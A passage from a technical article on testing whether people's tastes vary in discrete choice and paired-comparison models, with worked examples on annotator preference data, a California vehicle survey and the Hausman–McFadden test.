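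Simulations by Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana confirm that the test detects more than differences between people. It had good power against two equal groups with different coefficients, normally distributed coefficients, and a nested logit, in which people may all have the same coefficients but some options share part of their random utility. With three options, testing the full choice was more powerful than testing pairs of options taken from the same data. So if annotators pick the best of several answers, converting their choices into pairs before testing loses information.

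### When one choice per person gives no test

The test can't be used with a saturated model, because such a model reproduces the observed shares exactly. Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana give two cases, a model with only a constant and a model whose regressors are a complete set of category indicators. The mean residual in each category is then zero, and since p is constant within a category, the mean moment is also zero. The same happens when all comparisons have the same gap in length, and Z becomes 0/0.

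A sharp division in the population can also be undetectable. Suppose half of the annotators have coefficient 2 and half have coefficient −2. The pooled share is then 50% at every gap, the fitted coefficient is zero, and the data have the same distribution as data from indifferent annotators. No test on single choices can tell the two populations apart, however large the sample. The moment is also zero, because 1 − 2p is zero for every comparison.

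Models with a separate reward for each item are often close to saturated. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, write such a model as a logistic regression whose feature difference is +1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. For n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pair probabilities and n − 1 free rewards, which leaves 0 degrees of freedom for testing with two items, 1 with three and 36 with ten. Training data for language models can be too sparse to use even these, because preference datasets often have only one comparison per prompt, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. If each response appears once and has its own reward, the model can fit every choice, so the test has to rely on features that many responses share.

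With three items, the number left over is a residual that runs in a cycle. Let R(A,B) be the number of times A beat B minus the number that the fitted model expects, so that R(B,A) = −R(A,B). Fitting the model makes the residuals of each item add up to zero:

R(A,B) + R(A,C) = 0, R(B,A) + R(B,C) = 0, R(C,A) + R(C,B) = 0.

It follows that R(A,B), R(B,C) and R(C,A) all equal a common value R. Every entry of the summed moment matrix is then R times a known number, so the three entries for the two free rewards depend on the data only through R, and the test has one degree of freedom.

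For example, suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have lengths 0, 1 and 2, and the same two groups of annotators compare each pair equally often. The medium answer beats the short one in 69.0% of comparisons, as does the long answer against the medium one, and the long answer beats the short one in 74.1%. The closest Bradley–Terry model predicts 65.2%, 65.2% and 77.9%. Medium over short, long over medium and short over long each occur 3.8 percentage points more often than predicted, so the departure from the model is a pure cycle. The pooled preferences are still transitive, because the long answer wins most comparisons against each of the others.

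The direction of the cycle depends on how people differ. Variation in taste for length affects the short–long comparison most, because those two answers differ most in length. If each answer's appeal varied independently across people, every comparison would get the same amount of extra variance, and small differences of that kind would push the cycle in the opposite direction. Since a cyclic residual of either sign may come from differences between people, a one-sided test is safe only if the analyst knows the pattern of variation.

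Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, develop tests for such cycles. Their theory is mainly for comparisons that record a numerical margin, such as the score in a match. They let ν_ij be the mean margin of item i over item j, and show that their tests can detect a lack of fit only if the compared pairs include a triad with

ν₁₂ + ν₂₃ + ν₃₁ ≠ 0.

If the graph of comparisons is a tree, with no cycles, the statistic is always zero. For wins and losses under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds take the place of ν. In the example with three answers, they sum to 0.55 around the cycle.

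Singh and Davidov also found persistent cycles among NBA basketball teams. Game results don't depend on judges' preferences, so these cycles presumably come from how particular teams match up. A cycle in pairwise data rules out a single score per item, but it doesn't show whether the items or the judges cause it.

### Several choices by the same person

Repeated choices add evidence that is missing from pooled shares, because a person's taste affects all of that person's answers. Chesher's argument applies to a person's whole set of choices in the same way as to a single one. Given β, the probability of the set is the product of the probabilities of the choices, so its log-likelihood is a sum. Person i's score is therefore Σ_t e_t d_t, where e_t = y_t − p_t is the residual of choice t, and the moment is

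M_i = (Σ_t e_t d_t)(Σ_t e_t d_t)′ − Σ_t p_t(1 − p_t) d_t d_t′.

The analyst adds up the score within each person before squaring it. Hahn, Moon and Shi (2022), in *Test of Neglected Heterogeneity in Dyadic Models*, derive this form for a varying intercept and trace it to a score test that Breusch and Pagan introduced for panel data in 1980. Multiplying out the square gives

M_i = Σ_t e_t(1 − 2p_t) d_t d_t′ + Σ_{s≠t} e_s e_t d_s d_t′.

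The first sum is the same as the one-choice moment. The second contains the products of residuals from different choices by the same person. If everyone has the same coefficients and answers independently, those products average zero. If some people like long answers more than others, the same person's residuals on length comparisons tend to have the same sign.

Suppose all comparisons have a gap of 1, where the one-choice test has no power, and each annotator makes two choices. The fitted probability is 69.0% for everyone, but the true probability is 88.1% for half the annotators and 50% for the other half, so each person's true probability differs from the fitted one by 19.0 percentage points. The covariance between a person's two residuals is therefore 0.190² = 0.036, and dividing by the variance of a residual, 0.214, gives a correlation of 0.17. A person's two choices agree 64.5% of the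 time, compared with 57.3% for independent choices with the same pooled share. A two-sided test needs about 280 people to detect this correlation with 80% power.

Repeated choices also help where the one-choice test works. With the earlier mix of gaps of 1 and 3, a test on the products alone needs roughly 150 people making two choices each (300 choices in total), compared with about 425 people making one choice each. The advantage grows with the number of choices per person, because someone who makes two choices contributes one pair of residuals, while someone who makes ten contributes 45. For the same total number of choices, ten per person gives nine times as many pairs as two per person, but from a fifth as many people. Too few people would make the large-sample approximation unreliable and represent the wider population poorly.

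Several choices per person can distinguish populations that look identical when each person makes only one. At every possible gap, the three populations below choose the longer answer equally often, so the one-choice test rejects equally often in all three.

| Population | Correlation between two residuals of one person, both gaps 1 |
|---|---|
| Half have coefficient 2, half have coefficient 0 | 0.17 |
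| Everyone has coefficient 2, but half of all clicks are random | 0 |
| Three quarters have coefficient 2, one quarter have coefficient −2 | 0.51 |

When two equal groups have preferences at 2 and −2, the difference cannot be detected from one choice per person. With two choices per person, the correlation between them is 0.58, and about two dozen people would be enough to detect the difference.

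A wrong link function does not make the products differ from zero on average if each person's comparisons are independent random draws from the same pool. The fitted model sets the average of e·d over the whole pool to zero, and for two independent draws with no lasting differences between people, the average product is the square of that average, which is also zero. In the random-click population with gaps of 1 and 3, e·d averages +0.087 at the small gap and −0.087 at the large one. The products therefore have a positive mean when a person gets the same gap twice and an offsetting negative mean otherwise. If some annotators got only small gaps and others only large ones, every product would have a mean of +0.008, and the test would eventually reject even though nobody's taste differs. Random assignment thus prevents errors that affect the first sum in M_i from also affecting the second.

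Hahn, Moon and Shi prove that the test also has some power when a person's effect is correlated with the explanatory variables, although its derivation assumes that the two are independent. So an analyst can reject the null hypothesis in data where people partly choose what they respond to, but the size of the statistic is then harder to interpret.

### Clustered standard errors and random-effects tests

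Many analysts already compute most of what this test needs. The ordinary standard errors of a logit come from A⁻¹, where A = Σ p(1 − p)dd′ is the negative Hessian. Clustered standard errors, which allow for dependence within a person, come from A⁻¹BA⁻¹, where B is the sum over people of the squared personal scores. Summing M_i over people gives B − A, so the test checks whether clustered and ordinary standard errors differ by more than chance would explain.

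Robust standard errors without clustering replace B with B₀ = Σ e²dd′, which separates the two sums in M_i. The difference B₀ − A is the one-choice moment, and B − B₀ is the sum of the products between different choices by the same person. A large gap between unclustered robust and ordinary standard errors suggests that the curve is wrong or that people differ. A large gap between clustered and unclustered robust standard errors suggests dependence within people.

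In the example with a gap of 1 and two choices each, B/A is 1.17, so the clustered standard error is only 8% larger than the ordinary one. With ten choices each, the ratio is 1 + 9 × 0.17 ≈ 2.5 and the standard error is 59% larger. Vieira, Smith and Salgueiro study ratios of this kind for sampling variances in *Misspecification Effects in the Analysis of Panel Data*, using the British Household Panel Survey. Their clusters come from the survey's multistage sampling, and clustering tends to push the ratio above one. A ratio above one is commonly taken as a warning that ordinary standard errors overstate precision. In the score test, it is also a sign that coefficients may vary between people, because such variation would produce the same excess.

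Biostatisticians reached the same statistic while asking whether people in the same family, region or clinic are more alike than a logistic regression predicts. They start from a random-effects model, in which each cluster has its own unobserved deviation, and test whether the variance of these deviations is zero. In 1990 Alfred Hamerle proposed a simple version for panel studies. *Test of homogeneity of binary data with explanatory variables* (Commenges, Letenneur and colleagues, 1994) developed a version for binary outcomes that needs only simple calculations beyond an ordinary logistic regression. The paper used it to test whether cognitive impairment in elderly people varies between places after accounting for known risk factors. *Generalized Score Test of Homogeneity Based on Correlated Random Effects Models* (Commenges and Jacqmin‐Gadda, 1997) extended the approach to deviations correlated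 across subjects, as they would be for relatives or neighbouring regions.

Xihong Lin's 1997 test allows several random effects at once. *A Score Test for Variance Components in Generalized Linear Models*, a set of notes that rederives the test, gives the score as half the trace of a matrix. To form this matrix, a term from the second derivatives is subtracted from the suitably weighted outer product of the residuals, and the difference is multiplied by the random effects' design. For a logit with one random coefficient per feature, the scores are the diagonal entries of ½ Σ_i M_i.

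Zhu and Zhang (2006), in *Generalized Score Test of Homogeneity for Mixed Effects Models*, call the first sum in M_i the overdispersion term and the second the pairwise correlation term. When the model is correct the two are uncorrelated, so an analyst can test each separately. For one coefficient, their formula for the variance gives the pairwise test as

Z = Σ_i Σ_{s≠t} e_s e_t d_s d_t / √( 2 Σ_i Σ_{s≠t} p_s(1 − p_s) p_t(1 − p_t) d_s² d_t² ).

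No correction for estimating β is necessary here, because the products are uncorrelated with the score. Hahn, Moon and Shi show that the correction also becomes unnecessary when both the number of people and the number of observations per person grow. The lack of correlation helps explain their result, because the products dominate the statistic in that case. With few choices per person, the full version of M_i still needs the correction for its first sum.

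Zhu and Zhang mention an example with binary responses, from Jacqmin-Gadda and Commenges, in which the full statistic equals the pairwise term. The same is true of length comparisons with a single gap, because fitting the model sets the first sum to zero. When the two terms differ, the pairwise term is better evidence about people, because errors in the curve affect it less.

### Taste and noise

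Residuals can be correlated within people even if everyone values the same things in the same proportions, because some annotators choose more carefully than others. A careful annotator more reliably picks the option with the higher modelled reward. Khorasani and colleagues write the probability of a choice as σ of the reward gap divided by a noise scale, so more noise moves the probability towards one half. In their model, the scale varies between prompts but not between people. They caution that a scale estimated from data may reflect unclear tasks or errors in the fitted rewards as well as real noise in the annotations.

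Swait and Bernardino (2000), in *Distinguishing taste variation from error structure in discrete choice data*, show how choice models confound differences in taste with differences in the error term. They studied three transoceanic air travel markets, letting the error structure differ between them. Tastes were partly the same in all three despite marked cultural differences, and two of the markets were much more like each other than like the third. A model that assumed the same error structure for all three could have attributed some of the differences between them to taste.

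Differences in noise alone leave a recognisable pattern in the coefficients. If person i has the same preferences as everyone else but a different noise scale, then β_i = λ_i β, where λ_i is larger for more careful people and averages 1. The variance matrix of the coefficients is

Ω = Var(λ) ββ′,

so the coefficients vary only along the line through the fitted coefficient vector. The corresponding part of the moment is β′Mβ, which is M with the feature difference d replaced by the fitted reward gap β′d. Any variation in another direction changes the rate at which people trade one feature against another, which noise cannot do.

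Suppose, for example, that answers have two features, length and politeness. In half of the comparisons, one answer is longer by 1 and both are equally polite. In the other half, one answer is more polite by 1 and both are equally long. In each of the following populations, people pick the longer answer 69% of the time and the more polite answer 69% of the time.

| Coefficients on (length, politeness) | Two length questions | Two politeness questions | One of each |
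|---|---|---|---|
| Half (2, 0), half (0, 2) | +0.17 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| Four equal groups: (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 2) | +0.17 | +0.17 | 0 |
| Half (0, 0), half (2, 2) | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.17 |

Each entry is the correlation between two residuals of the same person. Differences in noise would produce only the last population, in which half of the annotators choose reliably and half click at random. The correlation between a person's answers to different kinds of question separates the three populations, which questions about length alone can't do. This correlation corresponds to the off-diagonal entry of M.

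To test for differences in taste, an analyst can first remove the component that noise would explain. Stack the q distinct entries of the summed moment in a vector m with variance matrix V, and let a be the weights for which a′m = β′Mβ. Small differences in noise shift the mean of m in the direction Va. The statistic

m′V⁻¹m − (a′m)² / (a′Va)

is unaffected by a shift in that direction, and it follows a chi-square distribution with q − 1 degrees of freedom when people differ at most slightly in noise. It is the full information-matrix statistic minus the statistic for noise alone, and it uses the same kind of adjustment that Gu's C(α) tests make for the mean coefficients. In the example with two features, it asks whether the three correlations are equal.

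With a single feature, q is 1 and the subtraction leaves nothing. Annotators who appear not to care about length could just as well be inattentive. Separating taste from noise in this way requires at least two features that people might trade off.

The subtraction removes noise completely only when the differences in noise are small, since the formula comes from an expansion around a common coefficient vector. If careless annotators are common, it is safer to fit a model with a noise scale for each person and then test its residuals for correlation. The subtraction also discards some real disagreement. If three quarters of the people have coefficients (2, 2) and one quarter have (−2, −2), the minority wants the opposite of the majority on everything, but all of that variation lies along the fitted vector, so the adjusted test treats it as noise. The size of the correlation is a partial safeguard.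 It is 0.51 in this case, whereas differences in noise alone cannot push it above 0.28 when the pooled share is 69%, a limit reached when some people always pick the favourite and the rest click at random.

Experiments that repeat the same question can avoid the noise scale. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) uses data in which participants faced each of 17 menus several times. The null hypothesis is that on every menu all participants favour the same option, meaning that each picks it more than half the time, though some may do so more reliably than others. There are 2¹⁷ (131,072) possible patterns of shared favourites. The paper computes a likelihood-ratio statistic for each and keeps the smallest, 3,363, which rejects the null hypothesis with p < 0.001. Differences in noise can't cause this rejection, because a careless participant still favours the same option as a careful one with the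 same preferences, but a minority with reversed preferences can. The method needs many repetitions because it estimates a separate probability for each participant on each menu. It also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but people who remember their previous answer may repeat it.

### Order effects and shared items

Features of the questionnaire can create the same correlations as differences between people. For example, many people favour an option because of its position on the screen. If this bias is the same for everyone, adding a constant to the logit for the option listed first corrects for it. Fang and colleagues describe the equivalent in sport, a covariate for home advantage. Leaving the constant out makes the curve too flat even when the order is random, because the bias sometimes helps the favourite and sometimes the underdog. The one-choice test then shows too many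 upsets.

Position bias that varies between people is a harder problem. Suppose half the annotators pick the left option 65% of the time on evenly matched pairs, and the other half pick it 35% of the time. The residuals for "left option won" then have a correlation of 0.09 within a person. If the order is random, the bias is unrelated to length, and the products of a person's residuals, weighted by the feature differences, still average zero. But if the interface always shows the longer answer on the left, a preference for the left cannot be distinguished from a preference for length. Even with a random order, an analyst who adds a constant to the model should leave the constant's entries out of a test for differences in taste, because those entries measure whether people differ in position bias.

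Shared items are a problem whenever an annotator sees the same response in more than one comparison. Suppose a response wins each of two comparisons 70% of the time because it is funny, but the model has no feature for humour and gives it a 50% chance in both. Each residual then averages +0.2, and if the response is longer by 1 both times, the average product for one annotator is 0.04. The two groups with different tastes for length gave a similar value, 0.036, but here the annotators all have the same tastes, and the correlation comes from the model's error about the response.

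The model of Hahn, Moon and Shi is for data in which every observation belongs to two units, such as exports from one country to another. One part of their statistic sums the scores over all observations with the same sender before squaring, and the other does the same for each receiver. If annotators and responses replaced senders and receivers, the analyst would compute one sum within annotators and another within responses. A large sum within responses indicates that the reward function misjudges particular items, and is a reason to doubt the sum within annotators. The standard proof for testing both parts together in linear models, published by Honda in 1985, assumed that two uncorrelated statistics that are each normal in large samples must also be jointly normal, which is false in general. Hahn, Moon and Shi supply a different argument.

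When many people answer the same questions, the analyst can use a more direct check. For each pair of questions, the analyst compares the average product of residuals from the same person with the average product from two different people. An error in how the model describes the items affects both averages equally, so the difference between the averages measures only dependence among the same person's answers. This amounts to replacing each question's fitted probability with its observed share. That makes the model saturated, which would rule out the one-choice test, but the products of residuals from the same person are still informative.

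Even after all of these checks, successive answers may still depend on each other. Winkelmann and Xu (2021) note that excess variation in repeated binary choices may come from unobserved differences between people or from dependence between choices. An annotator who has just rewarded a long answer may be more inclined to reward the next long one, even if everyone started with the same taste. This kind of dependence should make the correlation strongest between neighbouring choices and weaker between distant ones, whereas with a lasting difference in taste, the first choice would be correlated with the last as strongly as with the second.

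## A survey of vehicle choice and the test by added variables

McFadden and Train turned the score test for varying tastes into a procedure that any logit program can run, for choices among any number of options:

1. Fit the logit with one coefficient per feature and compute the fitted probability of each option.
2. For each feature t whose coefficient may vary across people, compute m_t, its mean over the options on offer, with each option weighted by its fitted probability.
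3. For each option i, compute z_ti = ½(x_ti − m_t)².
4. Add these artificial variables to the logit and fit it again.
5. Use a likelihood-ratio or Wald test of whether their coefficients are all zero. The degrees of freedom are the number of added variables, leaving out any that are linear combinations of the original features.

For example, suppose three cars have 1, 2 and 3 units of luggage space and fitted probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The weighted mean of luggage space is 2.3, so z is 0.845, 0.045 and 0.245 for the three cars. The weighted mean of z is 0.305. Someone who picks the smallest car contributes 0.845 − 0.305 = 0.54 to the evidence that tastes for luggage space vary. Someone who picks the middle car contributes −0.26, and someone who picks the largest contributes −0.06. If the logit is correct, these contributions average zero. A positive average means that people choose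 options far from the weighted mean of luggage space more often than the logit predicts.

### Why added variables give a score test

The contributions in the example are the score for the variance of the luggage coefficient. McFadden and Train write a mixed logit with a variance η_t for each coefficient and, like Chesher, take the slope of the log-likelihood at η_t = 0. For a person who chooses option i, this slope is z_ti minus the weighted mean of z_t. Adding z_t to the plain logit with a coefficient of zero gives the same slope, because in any logit the slope with respect to a feature's coefficient is the feature's value for the chosen option minus its weighted mean. The mixed logit and the logit with added variables are different models, but a score test uses only the slope at the point where both reduce to the plain logit, so the test is the same for both. The likelihood-ratio and Wald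 tests in the last step are equivalent to this score test in large samples.

With two options, let d be the difference in a feature and p the fitted probability of the first option. The first option's feature is (1 − p)d above the weighted mean and the second's is pd below it, so the added variable differs between them by

½[(1 − p)² − p²]d² = ½(1 − 2p)d².

This is half the quantity that multiplies the residual in the test for pairwise comparisons, but the constant factor does not affect the test.

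A third option can reveal divisions that single pairwise choices hide. The earlier population is split evenly between coefficients of 2 and −2 on length. If each annotator picks the best of three answers with lengths 0, 1 and 2, the fitted coefficient is still zero, so the logit predicts that each answer gets a third of the choices. But only 11.7% of annotators pick the medium answer, because each group prefers one of the extremes. The added variable is ½ for the extremes and 0 for the medium answer, so including it lets the logit fit the larger shares of the extremes.

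However, a population that agreed in disliking medium-length answers could produce the same shares. Multiplying out the square shows why. Apart from a constant that is the same for every option in a choice set, z_t equals

½x_t² − m_t x_t.

The first term is an ordinary squared feature, which also matters if everyone's utility is curved. The second depends on the other options through m_t. If all annotators disliked medium answers, a medium answer would lose to a short one 79% of the time, compared with half the time in the divided population. An analyst can therefore include x_t² in the original logit, so that the test relies on how choices change with the rival options. This requires choice sets that differ enough for m_t to vary.

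For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a vehicle is electric, the square adds no information because x² = x, so the test depends only on changes in the predicted electric share. If some people like electric vehicles and others avoid them, a second electric vehicle mostly takes buyers from the first, and the total electric share rises by less than a single logit predicts.

### Two simulated populations

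McFadden and Train tried the method on two simulated populations choosing among three options, with 1,000 samples of 1,000 choices each. They also simulated each design with identical tastes to measure how often the test wrongly rejected that assumption.

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of the two groups | (−0.5, 1) and (1.5, 1) | (2, 0) and (0, 2) |
| False rejections at the 5% level | 5.0% | 3.9% |
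| Power at the 5% level | 8.2% | 39.8% |
| Power at the 10% level | 15.6% | 52.4% |

In the first design, only one of the three options has a nonzero value of the feature people disagree about, and that value is plus or minus one half. Mixing the two groups moves that option's share by at most 1.2 percentage points from the share the mean coefficients predict. With 1,000 choices, the expected value of the Z statistic is about 0.6, far below the 1.96 required for a two-sided test, and 80% power would require about 23,000 choices. McFadden and Train observe that this kind of heterogeneity is hard to distinguish from extra noise.

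The second design has larger gaps between options, and each group cares about a different feature. In one of eight choice sets, one option is good on the first feature and bad on the second, another is the reverse, and the third is neutral on both. The logit with mean coefficients gives each option a third of the choices. But each group has a clear favourite among the first two, so the neutral option gets only 24.5%.

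Because power was low, McFadden and Train advise analysts who use such tests as a diagnostic to set a lenient significance level, at the risk of admitting too much heterogeneity. They give this advice for their test of an existing mixture, which they expect to have similarly low power. The advice makes sense when a rejection only prompts the analyst to try a richer model, but less so when the analyst wants to report the rejection as evidence that people's preferences differ.

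Mariel, De Ayala and colleagues (2010), in *Selecting random parameters in discrete choice experiment for environmental valuation*, ran simulations based on a survey about protecting Jaizkibel, a natural area in the Basque Country. Each simulated sample had 2,448 choices among three options. When the coefficient on the annual payment had a standard deviation of half its mean, the added-variable test at the 5% level detected the variation in all 500 samples. The detection rate fell to 27.6% when the standard deviation was a quarter of the mean, and to 5.2%, about the rate of false alarms, when it was an eighth.

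Power depends on more than a coefficient's spread relative to its mean. For the coefficient on bird protection, the test rejected in only 3.6% of samples even when the standard deviation was half the mean. A difference of one standard deviation in taste could change utility by at most 0.3 for bird protection, but by 7.5 for the payment, because the payment ranged up to €100. Mariel and colleagues also fitted mixed logits and checked the t-statistic of the estimated standard deviation, a common way to decide which coefficients vary. That method detected variation more often, but it also rejected a true null for the payment coefficient in 15.4% of samples at a nominal 5% level.

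### Six vehicles and 4,654 respondents

McFadden and Train applied the test to a survey from California, which was preparing quotas for vehicles that run on methanol, compressed natural gas or electricity. The state wanted to know how readily people would accept these vehicles and whether it would need to subsidise them. David Brownstone and colleagues had asked each of 4,654 respondents to choose among six vehicles. They used an experimental design to select the six from 120 profiles that combined four fuels, five sizes and six body types. The descriptions included price, range, operating cost and the availability of refuelling stations.

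The plain logit has 21 coefficients and a log-likelihood of −7,391.83. Adding 12 artificial variables raises the log-likelihood to −7,356.61. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference, 70.4, and the 5% critical value with 12 degrees of freedom is 21.0, so the test rejects the hypothesis that all respondents have the same tastes.

McFadden and Train used a loose criterion to decide which coefficients might vary, requiring only a t-statistic above 1 in absolute value on the added variable. Six features met it, and their coefficients were all allowed to vary in the mixed logit that followed. In the table below, the second column of numbers is the square root of the coefficient on the added variable. The expansion behind the test makes that coefficient a rough estimate of the variance of tastes, so its square root is comparable with the standard deviation from the mixed logit.

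| Feature | t-statistic of added variable | Standard deviation it implies | Standard deviation in mixed logit | t-statistic in mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 5.0 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Electric | 4.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Natural gas | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Size | 2.3 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Station availability | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Luggage space | 1.1 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 4.4 |

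Brownstone and Train had already analysed these data by fitting a series of mixed logits and comparing them with likelihood-ratio tests. They settled on a model with four varying coefficients, on electric vehicles, natural gas, size and luggage space. The test by added variables identified the same four, plus operating cost and station availability, with much less computation. Letting all six coefficients vary in the mixed logit, instead of four, raises the log-likelihood significantly, from −7,375.34 to −7,358.93.

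A conventional cut-off of 1.96 for the t-statistics would have excluded luggage space and station availability, although the coefficients of both vary significantly in the mixed logit. McFadden and Train warn that the individual t-statistics are unreliable because the added variables are not independent of each other and because the options may share attributes that the survey didn't record. The joint test is more reliable for detecting variation than the separate statistics are for identifying which coefficients vary. The mixed logit results don't establish which ones vary either, because McFadden and Train found several other combinations of varying coefficients that fit as well or slightly better, including some with features that the t-statistics had excluded. They suggest that omitted variables or interactions may also cause the apparent variation.

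The estimates for operating cost are another reason for caution. The mixed logit has a mean coefficient of −1.8 and a standard deviation of 4.5. If the coefficients are normally distributed, about a third of respondents would prefer a vehicle that costs more to run. More likely, the varying coefficient also reflects other errors in the model. McFadden and Train similarly say that the random effects in the four-coefficient model are so large that they probably reflect unobserved similarities between vehicles as well as differences in taste.

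Pardoe (2007) posted code for running the test on the survey data to a software mailing list, under the title *RPL/ML McFadden/Train specification test*. The code reproduced the published results, "although not exactly for some reason".

### Keeping the added terms in the model

Adding the artificial variables moved all 21 original coefficients away from zero. All 21 are also further from zero in the mixed logit with six varying coefficients than in the plain logit. The coefficient on electric vehicles, for example, is −0.18 in the plain logit, −0.70 with the added variables and −1.57 in the mixed logit. The added variables appear to have undone part of the shrinkage that pooling causes.

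Chesher and Santos Silva (2002), in *Taste Variation in Discrete Choice Models*, developed an extended logit that keeps the additional terms as an approximate correction for varying tastes. It estimates the variances and covariances of those tastes without assuming a distribution for them, and analysts can fit it with ordinary logit software even when there are many options. Because the plain logit is a special case, the model also provides a test for taste variation. They suggest using this test to decide whether a full mixed logit is worth the effort, and they consider the approximation adequate on its own when tastes do not vary too much.

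The earlier example of annotators whose coefficient on length is either 0 or 2 shows how much variation is too much. The last column below is for a logit with the variance term added, using the true mean and variance of the coefficients, both 1.

| Gap in length | True share choosing longer | Logit with mean coefficient | Logit with variance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.6% | 62.2% | 61.5% |
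| 1 | 69.0% | 73.1% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 74.1% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 98.2% | 2.4% |

The correction is accurate for small gaps but far too strong for large ones. Estimating the variance from data with large gaps therefore tends to give too small a value, because the true variance would fit badly. This may be why the standard deviations implied by the added variables in the vehicle survey are mostly about half the mixed logit's or less. The test doesn't have this problem when people have identical preferences, because the variance term is then zero.

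### Testing a mixture that is already fitted

McFadden and Train also give a test of whether a fitted mixed logit needs more variation in tastes, for example in the coefficient on operating cost when only the coefficients on size and fuel vary. The analyst computes the artificial variables separately for each random draw of tastes used to fit the model, using that draw's choice probabilities. The analyst then averages the resulting slopes over the draws for each person, giving more weight to draws that make the person's actual choice more probable.

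This gives each person a score for the additional variance, as well as scores for the parameters already in the mixture. The analyst then regresses the number 1 on all the scores. If the fitted mixture is adequate, every score averages about zero and the regression explains almost nothing. If the scores for the additional variance help explain the constant, their average differs from zero, and letting the coefficient vary would raise the likelihood. The analyst does not need to fit the larger mixture, which would be slower to estimate because it has more dimensions.

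### Taking an option away

Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in revised form in 1984, test the logit by removing an option. In a logit, the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. An analyst can therefore discard everyone who chose a particular option, fit the logit to the remaining people and options, and expect roughly the same coefficients. If tastes vary, the remaining people are no longer typical of the population and the coefficients usually change. The test statistic is

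(b_R − b_F)′[V_R − V_F]⁻¹(b_R − b_F),

where b_F and b_R are the estimates from the full and restricted data and V_F and V_R are their variance matrices. It follows a chi-square distribution in large samples if the logit is correct.

Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households that owned an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. Removing the households without a dryer nearly tripled the coefficient on operating cost, from −0.013 to −0.036. The statistic was 20.9 with 6 degrees of freedom, enough to reject at the 1% level. When they removed the electric dryers instead, the coefficient on operating cost became positive and the statistic rose to 94.1. They stress that wrong explanatory variables could also explain the rejections. For instance, some households may have had no real choice between gas and electricity, and the survey didn't identify them.

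The test can be as powerful as a score test, but its power depends on which option the analyst removes. Hausman and McFadden calculated exact rejection rates for 1,000 choices from a nested logit in which two of three options share part of their random utility. In one case, with every test adjusted to reject a true null 5% of the time, the test had 80% power when one of the two similar options was removed and 75% when the dissimilar one was removed. The score test designed for the nested logit had 78% power.

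*New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models* (Fok and Paap, 2019) reports simulations less favourable to the Hausman–McFadden test. With four options and 400 choices, the test at the 5% level rejected a correct logit 15% of the time. Against a mixed logit with random intercepts, its power after correction for false alarms was 7% with 1,000 choices and 49% with 10,000. Fok and Paap propose a test that doesn't require choosing an option to remove. If the logit is correct, people who chose either of two given options follow a binary logit, with the same underlying coefficients for every pair. The new test checks whether one set of coefficients fits all the pairs, and its power in the same two cases was 16% and 66%. Fok and Paap did not compare it with the added-variable test.

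The Hausman–McFadden statistic can also be negative, which is impossible for a chi-square variable. Hausman and McFadden noticed this in small samples, where the difference between the two estimated variance matrices may not be positive definite. *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011) attributes the problem to an improper variance matrix and warns that the same flaw can invalidate positive values of the statistic too.

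Rouwendal raised a more basic objection in a 2017 discussion paper, arguing that these tests don't reveal failures of independence at all. The paper shows that if the model has a separate constant for every option, the data can't distinguish a logit from a more general model with additive random terms. A rejection then shows only that the systematic part of utility is wrong. Hausman and McFadden had already described their test as a joint test of independence and the choice of variables, but Rouwendal's argument rules out a failure of independence as the explanation for a rejection.

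In a mixed logit, removing an option changes the mix of tastes even if the model is correct, so comparing the estimates requires a correction. Hahn, Hausman and Lustig (2017), in *Specification test on mixed logit models*, derive it from Bayes' rule. Among people who chose one of the options that the analyst keeps, the probability of option j is

P(j) / Σ_k P(k),

where the sum runs over those options and each P is a mixed logit probability for the full choice set. Fitting this formula to the restricted data should give about the same distribution of tastes as the full data. Without varying tastes, the formula reduces to the restricted logit of the original test.

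In 100 simulated data sets, each with 2,000 consumers making three choices, the new test rejected a correct mixed logit 8% of the time at the 5% level. It almost always rejected a misspecified one that left out a term equal to price multiplied by a random number that differed between options as well as between people. The new test can therefore detect errors that lasting differences in taste would not explain, unlike the score test for an existing mixture, which tests for more variation in chosen coefficients.

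## False alarms and how simulation corrects them

The chi-square critical values for these tests are only approximate in finite samples, and their accuracy depends heavily on how the analyst estimates the variance of the moments. With the most convenient variance estimate, White's test can reject correct models more than half the time.

### The regression of ones

Chesher in 1983 and Tony Lancaster in 1984 showed that an analyst can run White's test with one linear regression. For each observation, the analyst computes the vector m_i, which holds the chosen entries of the matrix M, and the score s_i, both at the fitted parameters. The analyst then regresses the number 1 on the entries of m_i and s_i, without an intercept, and multiplies the R² by the sample size n. As in McFadden and Train's regression for a mixture that is already fitted, the regressors explain almost nothing when the model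 is correct, so n R² is small. The regression avoids the third derivatives of the log-likelihood that White's original formula required.

If W is the matrix whose rows are (m_i′, s_i′) and ι is a column of ones, the statistic is

n R² = ι′W(W′W)⁻¹W′ι.

The regression thus estimates the covariance matrix of the moments and scores with W′W/n. Amengual and colleagues call this estimate very noisy. Each entry of M multiplies two residuals and two features, so its variance involves products of four residuals and four features. A few surprising choices between very different options can make up most of the average of these products, and a sample may happen to contain none of them.

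Suppose an analyst has 100 comparisons, each with a feature difference of 1, and already knows the coefficient. The model correctly gives the favourite a 98% chance in each comparison, so the expected number of upsets is two.

| Upsets | Probability | n R² | Statistic with exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 100.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 27.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.9 | 4.6 |
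| 8 | 0.1% | 4.7 | 18.4 |

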